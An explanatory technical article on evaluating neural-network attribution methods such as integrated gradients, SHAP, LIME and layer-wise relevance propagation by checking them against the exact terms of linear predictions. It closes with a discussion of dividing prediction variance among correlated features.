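# Testing Neural Network Attribution Methods Against the Exact Terms of Linear Predictions

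## Attribution methods and the search for a known answer

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a loan application, into an output, such as a score for the class "dog" or an estimated risk of default. It does this through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and a person cannot tell from the weights which parts of the input mattered for a particular output. Attribution methods are meant to supply that information. They take a trained network and one input, and give each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its part in that prediction. For images, the scores form a saliency map, a heat map over the picture.

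People use such scores to contest a refused loan, audit a system for fairness or meet a duty of disclosure. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, warns that plausible but wrong explanations can do harm in these settings. It found no method that performed best under all conditions.

For a real network, nobody knows the correct scores, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of the field, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, before and after recoding numerical data into bands. SHAP's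 normalized score for age moved 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, while LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs. Part of the first gap may come from how the two methods define a score. Without the correct scores, a user can't tell from either result which method to believe. Even with a single method, the top-ranked feature can change when the same model is retrained from a new random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that this can happen with SHAP on 68% of 77 public datasets.

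### What the methods compute

Let $f(x)$ be the scalar output under study for an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and let $\phi_i$ be the score of feature $i$. Most methods compare the input with some state in which a feature is absent. Networks have no built-in way to represent absence, so the user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input from which to measure contributions. Common choices are all zeros, the mean of the data, a sample of training examples or, for images, a blurred copy. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline reversed the signs of most features' scores for the same method, model and input.

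Once there is a baseline, there is a total to divide up. A method satisfies completeness if its scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness constrains only the sum. A method could hand the whole difference to one arbitrary feature and still satisfy it.

The oldest and cheapest score is the **gradient**,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

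the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ moves slightly. Many saliency maps show its absolute value. The gradient uses no baseline and in general does not satisfy completeness. **Input times gradient** multiplies that rate by the feature's value,

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which amounts to assuming that the slope at $x$ held all the way from zero.

That assumption fails wherever the function flattens out. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with a single feature, at $x = 1$. The output has risen by 0.993 since $x = 0$, and the one feature is responsible for all of it, yet the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Both the gradient and input times gradient therefore report 0.034. **Integrated gradients**, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the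 baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, integrated gradients returns 0.993. Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

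**Occlusion** needs no gradients. It swaps a feature, or a patch of an image, for its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to $x_i'$ and everything else unchanged.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** works backwards through the network. It starts with the output $f(x)$ as the "relevance" of the last unit and passes it down one layer at a time. Under the basic version, the z rule, each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

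$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. Each input feature's score is the relevance it receives. The rule becomes unstable when a denominator is close to zero. Its scores sum to $f(x)$, which equals the difference in the definition of completeness only if the output at the baseline is zero.

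**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. In the version for networks the players are features. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

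with $N$ the set of all features. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Put the features in a random order, switch them one by one from baseline to actual value, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ goes over; its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of ways to compute or estimate these values. It commonly averages $v(S)$ over a sample of background data instead of using a single baseline point.

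**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the results:

$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(x_z) - g(z) \big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Each $z$ records which features a copy $x_z$ keeps, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. With a particular choice of weights and no penalty, the same regression gives the Shapley values, which is how one common version of SHAP estimates them.

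These formulas can give different answers even when each is computed correctly. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 with the baseline $(0, 0)$. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Occlusion with zeros gives each feature 1, so the attributions sum to 2, although the output is 1.

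Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices built into a method, often unstated: what the absence of a feature means, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing relevance between layers. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Their proposed ten-item reporting checklist has three items on the question (the model and its output, what counts as a feature, the baseline), four on the method (the treatment of absence, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical guarantees, the approximation error), and three on the evidence (sanity checks, a measure of faithfulness or stability, known ways of failing). The checklist makes a score reproducible, but to judge whether the score is correct, an evaluator needs something to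 compare it with.

### Where a known answer can come from

Most evaluations do not compare an attribution method's scores with a known answer, meaning the scores a correct method should return, fixed before anyone runs the method. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations, and grouped the proposals into 41 metrics. They classify each metric by the property it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and how much access to and control over the model or data it needs. The last criterion has five levels: a metric may use only the explanation and the input, observe the model's outputs, alter the input, alter the model, or require data or models prepared in advance. Only two of the 41 metrics are at the fifth level, and these are the ones that compare scores with a known answer.

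Tests at the lower levels have a recurring weakness. A popular one deletes features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction falls. But if the network was trained only on whole photographs, the prediction may fall because a picture with parts missing is unfamiliar input, not because the missing parts were important. Retraining the network on the altered pictures solves that problem, but the test then evaluates a different network. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that several studies of the evaluation metrics have found many of them unreliable, and attribute this to the lack of an external reference.

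Known answers usually come from three sources. The first is human annotation. For example, someone draws a box around the dog in an image, and the evaluator checks whether the highest attribution score falls inside it. Of the 119 publications that Dembinsky and colleagues list for tests against a dataset with a known answer, 69 use human annotations. These tests measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches human expectation, rather than fidelity, which is how well it matches what the model does. If the highest score falls on the grass instead of the dog, the method may have failed or the network may be using the grass, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the box.

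Controlled data, which the other 50 publications use, comes closer to providing a known answer. The evaluator generates a dataset in which only certain features can predict the label, trains a network until it predicts well, and takes those features as the answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for instance, overlays six kinds of geometric shape on cluttered backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background contains no information about the class, so any score assigned to it counts as an error. The paper acknowledges that this rests on an assumption about which parts of the image the network uses. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) argue in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that even a network that performs well on such data remains a black box, with no guarantee that it follows the intended reasoning. Controlled data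 also tends to show which features matter, such as a circle, but seldom how much each pixel should score, such as 0.3 for one pixel of the circle and 0.1 for its neighbor.

The third source is the model itself, when a person can read its structure, as with a linear regression, a decision tree or a small network with weights set by hand. Dembinsky and colleagues found only 12 publications that use this approach.

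A data-based known answer identifies which features are statistically related to the target, while a model-based one describes what the model computes from each feature. If two columns of a table are exact copies and a model puts all its weight on one of them, both are equally related to the target, but only one affects the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw the same distinction and use the model-based answer, as most evaluations of attribution methods do, though researchers dispute whether that is the answer users need.

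A model-based answer still requires a definition of "contribution", and that definition can favor one of the methods being tested. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's true importance as the fall in the output when they remove it, which is the formula for occlusion. For the product $x_1 x_2$ above, with zeros as the replacement, their definition gives 1 and 1, so integrated gradients and Shapley values, which both give 1/2 and 1/2, would count as wrong.

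### The linear predictor as a test

For one class of models this quarrel over definitions disappears. A linear predictor is an intercept plus a weighted sum of features, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and its difference from the baseline splits without remainder:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i (x_i - x_i').$$

Each term of a linear prediction is the contribution of one feature. It does not depend on the values of the other features, the order in which they change, or the path between baseline and input. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all return these terms if they use the same baseline. The terms give the correct size and sign for every feature without any guess about what a network learned. A method meant to divide a prediction among its features fails one of the simplest checks if it cannot recover them.

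The check still requires care with units. For $f(x) = 10 + 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at the point $(4, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the terms are 8 and 3. The gradient is 2 and 3, which puts the features in the opposite order because it correctly measures rates of change, not contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer criticize two earlier studies for using the coefficients of a linear regression as the known answer for SHAP, whose scores are contributions. LIME returns coefficients, but for standardized features, so an evaluator has to convert them before comparing.

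With such corrections in place, Carmichael and Scheirer tested several methods on models that are sums of separate, possibly curved parts, some of which combine several features. On four real datasets, they measured the cosine distance between the scores and the true contributions, where 0 means perfect agreement in direction. SHAP's average distance was never above 0.049, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. SHAP's low distances are partly expected, because in a sum of single-feature functions its formula recovers each part by construction, up to sampling error. LIME's large errors are more informative because they occurred on models far simpler than a typical deep network.

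Carmichael and Scheirer conclude from results like these that a method that does poorly on additive models should not be expected to do well on black boxes, where features combine in more numerous and complicated ways. But a method that does well on additive models can still do poorly on black boxes. Input times gradient recovers every term of a linear predictor exactly from a zero baseline, yet for a nonlinear function it can assign 0.034 to a feature that is responsible for 0.993. This leaves open what a perfect score on linear predictions would show about the same method's scores for a deep network.

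## The exact terms of one linear prediction

A linear predictor scores loan applicants on three features, with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and no intercept. An applicant with $x = (4, 2, 2)$ scores $8 - 2 + 1 = 7$. As before, subtracting the prediction at the baseline $r$ from the prediction at $x$ cancels any intercept and leaves one term, $w_j(x_j - r_j)$, for each feature. With a baseline of zeros, the applicant's terms are $(8, -2, 1)$, which sum to 7.

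Now let the baseline be $r = (1, 4, 2)$, say the average applicant, whose score is $-1$. The terms become $(6, 2, 0)$, which sum to 8, the difference between the applicant's score of 7 and the baseline score of $-1$. The model and the applicant are the same, but the second term has changed sign and the third is now zero. Both sets of terms are exact for their own baselines. The applicant's second value is above zero but below the average of 4, and because the weight is negative, a below-average value raises the score. The third value equals the average, so it contributes nothing to the difference between the two scores.

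### What else the terms depend on

The coding of categories affects the terms in the same way as the baseline. The third feature might be a housing code, with 0 for renting, 1 for a mortgage and 2 for owning outright. We can reverse the code, so that owning is 0 and renting is 2, and keep every applicant's score the same by changing the weight to $-0.5$ and the intercept to 1. But for an applicant who owns outright, the third term, measured from zero, drops from 1 to 0 because zero now means owning.

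Many datasets give each category its own yes/no column instead. If the three housing columns have weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, comparing our applicant with someone who has a mortgage gives terms of $-0.5$ and 1, because one column switches off and another switches on. Only the sum of these terms, 0.5, is meaningful, because adding 10 to all three weights and subtracting 10 from the intercept changes the terms to $-10.5$ and 11 but leaves the scores the same. An evaluator should therefore add up the values for all of a feature's columns before comparing anything. This can affect most of a dataset. In German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, such columns turn 20 features into 60.

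In a linear model, the contribution of a group of features is the sum of their terms. The second and third features together contribute $-2 + 1 = -1$ from a zero baseline, though the total hides their opposite signs. Mixing features can change the individual terms even when the function stays the same. If the model received the sum and the difference of those two features, it would compute the same function with weights of $-0.25$ and $-0.75$. The applicant's sum is 4 and the difference is 0, so the terms would be $-1$ and 0 instead of $-2$ and 1, with the same total. Changing units doesn't affect a term. Going from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the weight by 1,000 and divides the value and the baseline by 1,000, so the changes cancel.

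Finally, the terms are exact only for the linear sum itself. Logistic regression passes its sum (the log-odds) through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If our sum of 7 is a log-odds, the probability is 0.9991. Setting the second feature to zero changes the probability by about 0.0008, and setting the third to zero changes it by about 0.0016, so the third looks twice as important as the second although its term is half the size. This happens because the curve flattens as the sum grows, so an increase from 7 changes the probability less than an equal decrease does. A test on a logistic regression should therefore apply the attribution method to the log-odds.

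### Why the terms are the only candidate

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that any division of the 8 points other than the one given by the subtraction above would break at least one of three common requirements. The first is completeness. The second, called sensitivity, is that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. The third, linearity, is that each feature's score for a sum of two functions is the sum of its scores for each function, and that multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant.

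The predictor splits into the terms $2x_1$, $-x_2$ and $0.5x_3$. The function $2x_1$ doesn't depend on the second and third features, so sensitivity requires their attributions to be zero. Completeness then requires the first feature's attribution to equal the whole difference, $2 \times 4 - 2 \times 1 = 6$. The same reasoning gives 2 for the second feature in $-x_2$ and 0 for the third in $0.5x_3$. Linearity requires the attributions for the full predictor to be the sum of those for the three terms, which is $(6, 2, 0)$.

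For a smooth function that is not linear, they prove that the scores equal the gradient at some chosen point times $(x - r)$, plus a remainder. On inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most

$$\frac{L_x \, d \, M}{2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the greatest curvature of the function, and $L_x$ limits how far the scores can move when the function changes a little. The formula needs this last condition as an extra assumption. For a linear function $M = 0$ and the remainder disappears. For a deep network the bound may say very little, since it grows with the number of features, and a modest color photograph has about 150,000 of them.

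Taimeskhanov and Garreau see their result as a reason to drop completeness and sensitivity, which they consider too restrictive. They keep linearity and build scores up from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One choice of starting scores gives each feature the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range over all possible values. For $2x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, with inputs between 0 and 1, this gives 1.5 and 0, whereas the terms from zero are 2 and $-1$. Subtracting the average prediction, 0.5, from both scores gives 1 and $-0.5$, which are the terms from the average input $(0.5, 0.5)$. An evaluator who ran the linear test without this subtraction would fail this method for a difference in convention.

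### What each method returns

On a linear function the slope in feature $j$ is $w_j$ everywhere, which makes most attribution formulas simple. The gradient is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ for every applicant and every baseline. Input times gradient gives $w_j x_j$. Integrated gradients averages the constant slope and multiplies it by $x_j - r_j$, which gives $w_j(x_j - r_j)$. Occlusion changes only the term for feature $j$, so the output also falls by $w_j(x_j - r_j)$.

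Shapley values average over orders of switching, and here every order gives the same $w_j(x_j - r_j)$. If the method uses a background sample and fills in absent features independently of the present ones, $r_j$ is the sample's mean. (Versions that infer the absent features from the present ones can give other scores when features are correlated.)

The z rule starts with a relevance of 7 at the output and gives each feature a fraction $w_j x_j / 7$ of it, so each feature's score is $w_j x_j$. If the model has an intercept, some versions of the rule include it in the denominator, and the scores are still $w_j x_j$. Other versions leave it out. With these, adding an intercept of 7 would raise the prediction to 14 and double the scores to $(16, -4, 2)$, although no feature contributes more than before.

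The conversion for LIME follows from its standardized features, $z_j = (x_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation. Substituting $x_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j z_j$ into the predictor gives

$$f(x) = \Big(b + \sum_j w_j \mu_j\Big) + \sum_j (w_j \sigma_j) \, z_j,$$

so the coefficient LIME reports is $\theta_j = w_j \sigma_j$, provided no penalty shrinks it. If the standard deviations in our example were $(0.5, 3, 4)$, LIME would report $(1, -3, 2)$ and put the first feature last. Carmichael and Scheirer divide each coefficient by $\sigma_j$ to recover the weight and multiply by $x_j$ to get the term from zero. Multiplying $\theta_j$ by $z_j$ instead gives the term from the mean.

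They also adjust SHAP, whose scores are differences from an average. To compare these scores with terms measured from zero, they add back each true contribution's average over the background data. In our example, those averages are $(2, -4, 1)$, and adding them to the SHAP scores $(6, 2, 0)$ gives $(8, -2, 1)$.

| Method | Score on a linear model | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
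| Gradient | $w_j$ | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| Input times gradient; z rule without intercept | $w_j x_j$ | (8, −2, 1) | (8, −2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients; occlusion; Shapley values with independent replacement | $w_j(x_j - r_j)$ | (8, −2, 1) | (6, 2, 0) |
| LIME, before conversion | $w_j \sigma_j$ | (1, −3, 2) | (1, −3, 2) |

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this coincidence in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a method sensitive at size $n$ if, for every set of $n$ features, the features' scores add up to the drop in the output when all of them are set to zero. Occlusion meets this condition for single features by construction, and integrated gradients meets it for the full set. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, a variant of the z rule and a related method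 called DeepLIFT meet it at every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give the same scores.

They also measured how close real networks come to this. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features at each of several sizes and correlated each set's summed scores with the actual fall in the output when the set was removed. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size, because the network was in effect adding up the contributions of individual words. On image networks the methods disagreed, as they do on the product $x_1 x_2$.

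A linear test therefore cannot rank the methods it is most often used to compare, because integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all have zero error if the software works. The test is useful for checking the software. If a program returns $(2, -1, 0.5)$ instead of $(8, -2, 1)$, it has left out the multiplication by the input. If it returns $(8, -2, 1)$ when the user asked for the baseline $(1, 4, 2)$, it has ignored the baseline setting. Sampling is unlikely to explain an error, because for a linear model the outputs to which SHAP fits its regression lie exactly on a plane, and a modest number of samples is enough to fit it. Any remaining error usually comes from a penalty that shrinks small scores, or from a background sample whose mean differs from the one the evaluator assumed.

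The test input also matters. At $x = (1, 1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the weights equal the terms, so a program that returned the weights by mistake would pass.

### The same model with shifted inputs

One well-known criticism of attribution methods becomes easier to judge once the terms are explicit. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant $m$ to every input and compensate in the intercept:

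$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

The weights and predictions stay the same. In a network, the same adjustment to the first layer's intercepts leaves everything after it unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore give the same scores for both versions.

Their demonstration used a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from $-1$ to 0. The two versions had identical gradient maps, but their maps differed for input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and the z rule. Integrated gradients with a black image as its baseline gave the same map for both versions, because black is 0 in one encoding and $-1$ in the other, so the baseline shifts with the data. But when the shift was a checkerboard image instead of a constant, the black baseline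 failed too, and the checkerboard showed up in the heat maps.

If we subtract $(1, 4, 2)$ from every applicant and set the intercept to $-1$, the applicant in our example becomes $(3, -2, 0)$. Input times gradient changes from $(8, -2, 1)$ to $(6, 2, 0)$, the two sets of terms from the start of this section. The shift changes which point zero represents, and therefore changes the baseline.

A suitable shift can produce almost any scores. Recoding the applicant's values as $(0.5, -1, 10)$, a shift of $(-3.5, -3, 8)$, makes input times gradient return $(1, 1, 5)$. The intercept happens to stay at zero, the prediction is still 7, and the scores still sum to 7. Kindermans and colleagues used the same idea to design a shift from a drawing of a cat.

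Input times gradient correctly returned the exact terms from zero in each encoding, so it passes the linear test both times while failing the test of invariance. If the baseline moves with the data, from $r$ to $r + m$, the shift cancels in $w_j(x_j - r_j)$ and the terms don't change. Researchers should therefore state the baseline in terms of the original data ("the average applicant", "a black image"), never just as "zero". Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data, which has the same effect for a constant shift because zero then always represents the mean, but they caution that it will not help with every kind of transformation.

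### Measuring the distance from the known answer

Whether a method passes or fails can depend on how the evaluator compares its scores with the terms. The table compares five wrong answers with the known answer $(8, -2, 1)$. Rank correlation here compares the order of the signed scores.

| Returned scores | Cosine similarity | Correlation | Rank correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
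| Weights (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Terms from baseline (1, 4, 2): (6, 2, 0) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Doubled terms (16, −4, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Terms plus 10 (18, 8, 11) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Terms without signs (8, 2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The weights are the wrong quantity, but their cosine similarity to the exact terms is 0.97 because the first feature dominates both lists. They score better than the exact terms from the other baseline on cosine similarity, but worse on Euclidean distance.

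Cosine similarity compares directions, so multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change it. That suits heat maps, which software often rescales for display, but it hides the doubling that the z rule produces when its denominator leaves out the intercept. Correlation is unchanged both by this scaling and by adding the same amount to every score, even if that makes a negative score positive. Rank correlation is unchanged by anything that preserves the order of the scores. If the evaluator ranks scores by absolute value, even the last row of the table gets a perfect score.

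Euclidean distance detects all of these errors, but it depends on the units of the output and mostly on the largest terms. A distance of 6.1 is hard to interpret by itself. Dividing it by the length of the known answer, 8.3, gives an error of 73%.

The ranking of attribution methods can depend on how their errors are summarized. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests on 2,000 synthetic models, LIME and MAPLE, a method that uses a random forest to decide which data points count in a local linear fit, swapped ranks when the measure changed from average cosine distance to average Euclidean distance. The averages are also not quite comparable, because LIME produced explanations for 39% of the models and MAPLE for 80%. For a linear predictor, it is simpler to check every score against its term, allowing only for rounding. Summary measures are more useful where some error is unavoidable.

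### Coefficients as the known answer

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a public benchmark with leaderboards, used rank-based measures and took the coefficients of logistic regressions as the known answer. Apart from rank correlation, the measures include the share of each method's top features that also top the known answer, with variants that require the same sign, the same rank or both. On a dataset of applicants for home equity loans, with 23 features, they scored six methods on 1,000 test applicants:

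| Method | Rank correlation with coefficients | Same feature at same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.682 |
| Input times gradient | 0.291 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.029 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.046 |

Input times gradient did worse than random scores in the last column, even though it returns the exact terms relative to a zero baseline, up to a positive factor. The algebra above suggests that such results mostly show which methods return weights and which return contributions, though Agarwal and colleagues present them as a way to find the limitations of existing methods.

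Integrated gradients got a perfect score because the benchmark ran it with the option to multiply by the inputs turned off. The method as originally defined returns contributions, but turning this option off removes the factor $(x_j - r_j)$ and leaves the average slope, which on a linear model is the weight.

Returning contributions lowers a method's score by an amount that depends on the data. The rank correlation for input times gradient was 0.895 on a synthetic dataset, 0.215 on census incomes and $-0.047$ on diabetes records. Because rank correlation is symmetric, input times gradient and the gradient would trade places in the ranking if the known answer were the terms from zero. On the home equity data, input times gradient would then score 1.000 and the gradient 0.291.

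Another measure in the benchmark can be computed without a known answer. It is the change in predicted probability when a little random noise is added to the features a method ranks highest. The gradient also scored better on this measure, with 0.076 against 0.046 for input times gradient. This is weaker support for the gradient than it seems, because a small change to feature $j$ changes a linear sum by $w_j$ times that amount, whatever the feature's value. The measure is therefore largely a second test of whether a method finds the weights.

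Carmichael and Scheirer criticized two 2020 studies, one by Crabbé and colleagues and one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, for using coefficients. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, go further and decline to report OpenXAI's official scores for their own attribution method. A logistic regression has one set of coefficients, so a method scores best on the benchmark by giving the same explanation for every prediction. They took a classifier from the benchmark that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and compared pairs of defendants who differed in at most two features but got different predictions. The attribution scores from SHAP and their own method changed with the defendant's age and length of stay, while those from LIME and the gradient methods did not.

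Rawal and colleagues conclude that such constant scores are undesirable because they cannot explain individual predictions. That is fair if the question is what produced this defendant's score, but weights are the right answer to other questions, such as where to invest the next dollar in an example from Ancona and colleagues. Let the capital after ten years be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for investments of \$100,000 in the first asset and \$1,000 in the second. The first contributed \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second only \$10,000. The next dollar should still go to the second, for every investor, because it returns almost ten times as much. The gradient method that Rawal and colleagues plotted was integrated gradients as the benchmark runs it, without the factor $(x_j - r_j)$. With that factor restored, its scores on a linear model would change with age and length of stay too.

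## Dividing the variance of predictions by covariance

The terms of a linear prediction account for one applicant's score. A lender may also want to know why scores differ across a dataset of applicants. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much they differ. The variance of a linear predictor's scores splits into parts much as a single prediction does, except that some parts belong to two features at once.

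Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, so the variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. For $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k).$$

The intercept drops out because it is the same for everyone. An entry with $j = k$ is $w_j^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(x_j)$, the feature's own part. Every other entry is a joint part, which involves two features. Adding up all the entries for a given $j$ leaves one number per feature:

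$$\sum_k w_j w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = \mathrm{Cov}(w_j x_j, f).$$

This number is the feature's covariance share, and the shares sum to the variance of the predictions.

Take two features that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1. The covariances of the two terms are:

| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |
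| Term 2 | −1.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The four entries sum to 1.8, the variance of the predictions, and so do the two shares.

A feature can have large terms but account for none of the variance in predictions. If every applicant had the same income, income might add 8 points to every score, but it would explain none of the differences between scores. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews the political scientist Achen's distinction between "level importance", which is a feature's weight times its mean, and "dispersion importance", which concerns how much the output varies.

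### What a negative share means

The second term's share of the variance can be negative, here −0.6, because a share is a covariance. Applicants with a high first value tend to have a high second value too, so the second term usually lowers the score when the first raises it. If the second feature were the same for everyone, the variance of the score would rise from 1.8 to 4.

That rise is 2.2, not 0.6. To see how the two numbers are related, shrink term $t_j = w_j x_j$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$ for every applicant:

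$$\mathrm{Var}(f - \varepsilon t_j) = \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\varepsilon \, \mathrm{Cov}(t_j, f) + \varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(t_j).$$

For a small $\varepsilon$ the last part is negligible, and the variance falls by about $2\varepsilon$ times the share. Shrinking the first term by 1% lowers the variance by 0.048, and shrinking the second by 1% raises it by 0.012. Removing a term ($\varepsilon = 1$) lowers the variance by twice the share minus the feature's own part. For the second feature this is $-1.2 - 1 = -2.2$, so the variance rises by 2.2.

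### The dispute over the joint parts

Statisticians have argued about this division since at least 1960, mostly in connection with $R^2$, the fraction of a target's variance that a regression explains. They agree about the own parts, which are 4 and 1 here, but not about how to divide the joint part, which is −3.2 in total, between the terms.

Covariance shares give each feature half of the joint part. Hoffman proposed this in 1960, and Pratt defended it in 1987 as the only measure that meets a certain set of requirements. Another early proposal divides the joint part in proportion to the own parts. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (Schreck and Wiesenfarth, 2022) credits it to Engelhart. With own parts of 4 and 1 and a joint part of −3.2, this method assigns −2.56 of the joint part to the first feature and −0.64 to the second, so their shares are 1.44 and 0.36.

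A third approach is LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described it in 1980. It adds features to a regression one at a time, measures how much each one increases the explained variance, and averages each feature's increases over all orders. In our example, a regression with only the first feature gives it a weight of 1.2 instead of 2, because the features are correlated and the weight also reflects the missing second feature's effect. This regression explains $1.2^2 = 1.44$ of the variance, and adding the second feature explains the remaining 0.36. In the opposite order, the second feature gets a weight of 0.6 and explains 0.36, and the first adds 1.44. Feldman's PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition) averages the same increases but gives some orders more weight, depending on the data. With two features, it reduces to Engelhart's proportional split.

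LMG and PMVD agree here only because of the numbers in the example. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give a formula for two features from which one can find the correlation at which the order stops mattering. For weights of 2 and −1 it is exactly 0.8. At other correlations the methods part:

| Correlation | Variance | Covariance shares | LMG | PMVD |
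|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4, −0.6 | 1.44, 0.36 | 1.44, 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3, 0 | 2.625, 0.375 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 5, 2 | 4.625, 2.375 | 5.6, 1.4 |

(The zero in the second row is what a suppressor variable gets, although its weight is −1.)

Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), lists four criteria from the literature. The shares should sum to the explained variance, no share should be negative, a feature with a weight of zero should get no share, and a feature with a nonzero weight should get one. Grömping treats the first two as indispensable and rejects the Hoffman–Pratt division because it can produce negative shares. Grömping adds in a 2015 review that even today's advocates of the method regard negative shares as abnormal and in need of investigation. Schreck and Wiesenfarth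 disagree, pointing out that a feature can really lower the variance through its correlation with others. They also object that nobody has a clear interpretation of the quantities LMG and PMVD estimate.

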